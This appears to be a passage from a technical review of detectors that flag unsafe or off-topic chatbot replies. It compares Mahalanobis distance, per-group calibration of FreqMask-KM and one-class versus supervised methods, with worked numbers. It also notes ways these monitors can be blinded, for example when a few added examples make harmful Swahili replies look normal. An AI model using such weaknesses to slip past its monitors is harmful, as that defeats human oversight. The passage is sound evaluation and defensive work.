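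When the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the tens of thousands of examples in the Mahalanobis detector's data, the false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall on faults stayed the same. So few examples probably had such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, and a few very distant points can raise that variance a lot.

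Suppose 10,000 normal conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 50 units from the mean in that direction, a distance of 50 standard deviations. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the fitting data raises the variance to about 6, so the distance of the next one falls to about 20 standard deviations.

The same change could hide harmful conversations that stand out mainly in that direction, such as an abusive reply in Swahili, because they would also look more normal. It also can't be made until someone has noticed the new language and confirmed that some of the conversations are harmless.

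### Calibrating each group separately

Chen and colleagues' detectors had the same weakness. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 when the test included two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe replies, it flagged between 12% and 92% of this unfamiliar text, depending on the model.

One cause is that a single threshold doesn't suit every group of replies. In Llama 3, the overall 5% threshold was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 groups that had at least ten safe replies. In seven others it was below the median, so it flagged more than half of their safe replies. The researchers therefore used labelled examples to adjust the scores in each group c:

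g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

The estimated probability that the reply is unsafe is σ(g(x)), as in logistic regression. Using a single pair of constants with a positive slope would leave the ranking of replies, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Using different constants for each group can change the ranking. If a group has few labels, the method keeps its constants close to a pair fitted to the labels from all groups.

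For example, suppose harmless Spanish replies fall in one group with a distance of 8, and pushy sales replies fall in another with a distance of 5. A threshold of 6 flags the Spanish replies and misses the sales replies. If the labels lead to a = 1 in both groups, b = −7 in the first and b = 2 in the second, the scores become 1 and 7, and the same threshold flags only the sales replies.

This worked well because unsafe replies and new harmless text were concentrated in different groups. In every model, two to nine groups held half of the unsafe replies, and one to three other groups held half of the new harmless text. Calibrating with labels for 1% of each restored FreqMask-KM's AUROC to 0.96 or more. The detector then flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text, with recall between 68% and 98%.

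One percent here means about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones. At the insurer's fault rate of 0.5%, someone would have to read about 620,000 random turns to find that many unsafe ones. Far fewer labels still helped. With around ten examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89.

### Is a calibrated detector still one-class?

The calibrated version of FreqMask-KM is better described as a supervised classifier built on a one-class detector. It derives the groups and distances from safe replies, then uses labelled faults to determine how suspicious a reply is given its group and distance. The slope a_c can be negative, in which case replies closer to normal count as more suspicious.

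The offset b_c also lets the classifier judge a reply largely by its group. One of Llama 3's groups contained 60,372 unsafe replies and 510 safe ones, so a classifier that flagged every reply in that group would be right about more than 99% of them without measuring any distances.

The one-class approach was attractive because it didn't depend on known faults, and calibrating the detector with labels gives up some of that independence. If a new kind of fault fell in a group that the labels had marked as harmless, calibration would make it harder to detect. Chen and colleagues didn't test the calibrated detector on kinds of fault missing from the labels. Comparing the detector with a probe trained only on the calibration labels would show how much the groups and distances add.

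Adding 20 Swahili conversations to a Mahalanobis detector only widens its sample of normal conversations, so the detector on its own would still be one-class. MOOD's combined detector is not one-class, because it includes a guard trained on labelled faults and measures distances in that guard's hidden states.

### The missing comparison on off-topic messages

Neither study tests off-topic messages, and research on those offers only partial comparisons. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, built a one-class check for requests that a dialogue system can't handle. They divide the messages for each known intent into two groups and give each group a radius:

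r = μ + λσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the distances from the group's messages to its centre, and λ sets how wide the boundary is. The detector rejects a new message if it lies outside every group's radius. It needs only a small text encoder with 22 million parameters, which the researchers use without further training.

On three data sets, they report F1 scores for out-of-scope requests that are 0.85% to 17.12% higher than those of seven other methods. But those methods also learned from in-scope messages without labelled off-topic examples, so the results don't show how a one-class detector compares with a classifier trained on both.

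The boundaries may also be so tight that false alarms annoy users. With λ = 0.5, the setting for CLINC150, about 31% of a group's messages would lie outside its radius if the distances followed a bell curve. Some of those would fall inside another group's radius, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

*PersonaDrift* comes closer to a direct comparison. Its one-class SVM learned from the first ten days of each simulated user's replies, while its supervised classifiers trained on replies labelled as normal or off-topic. However, the SVM received four measurements, such as similarity to the expected reply, and the classifiers received full text embeddings, so any difference in performance could come from the input. The supervised classifiers did better on users whose replies they had trained on than on new users.

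An insurer could run the missing experiment on its own chatbot's messages. It would give both kinds of detector the same embeddings, set them to the same false positive rate, and leave one off-topic subject out of the classifier's training data, as in the fair tests described earlier. The results would show how much of the classifier's advantage depends on training with examples of that subject.
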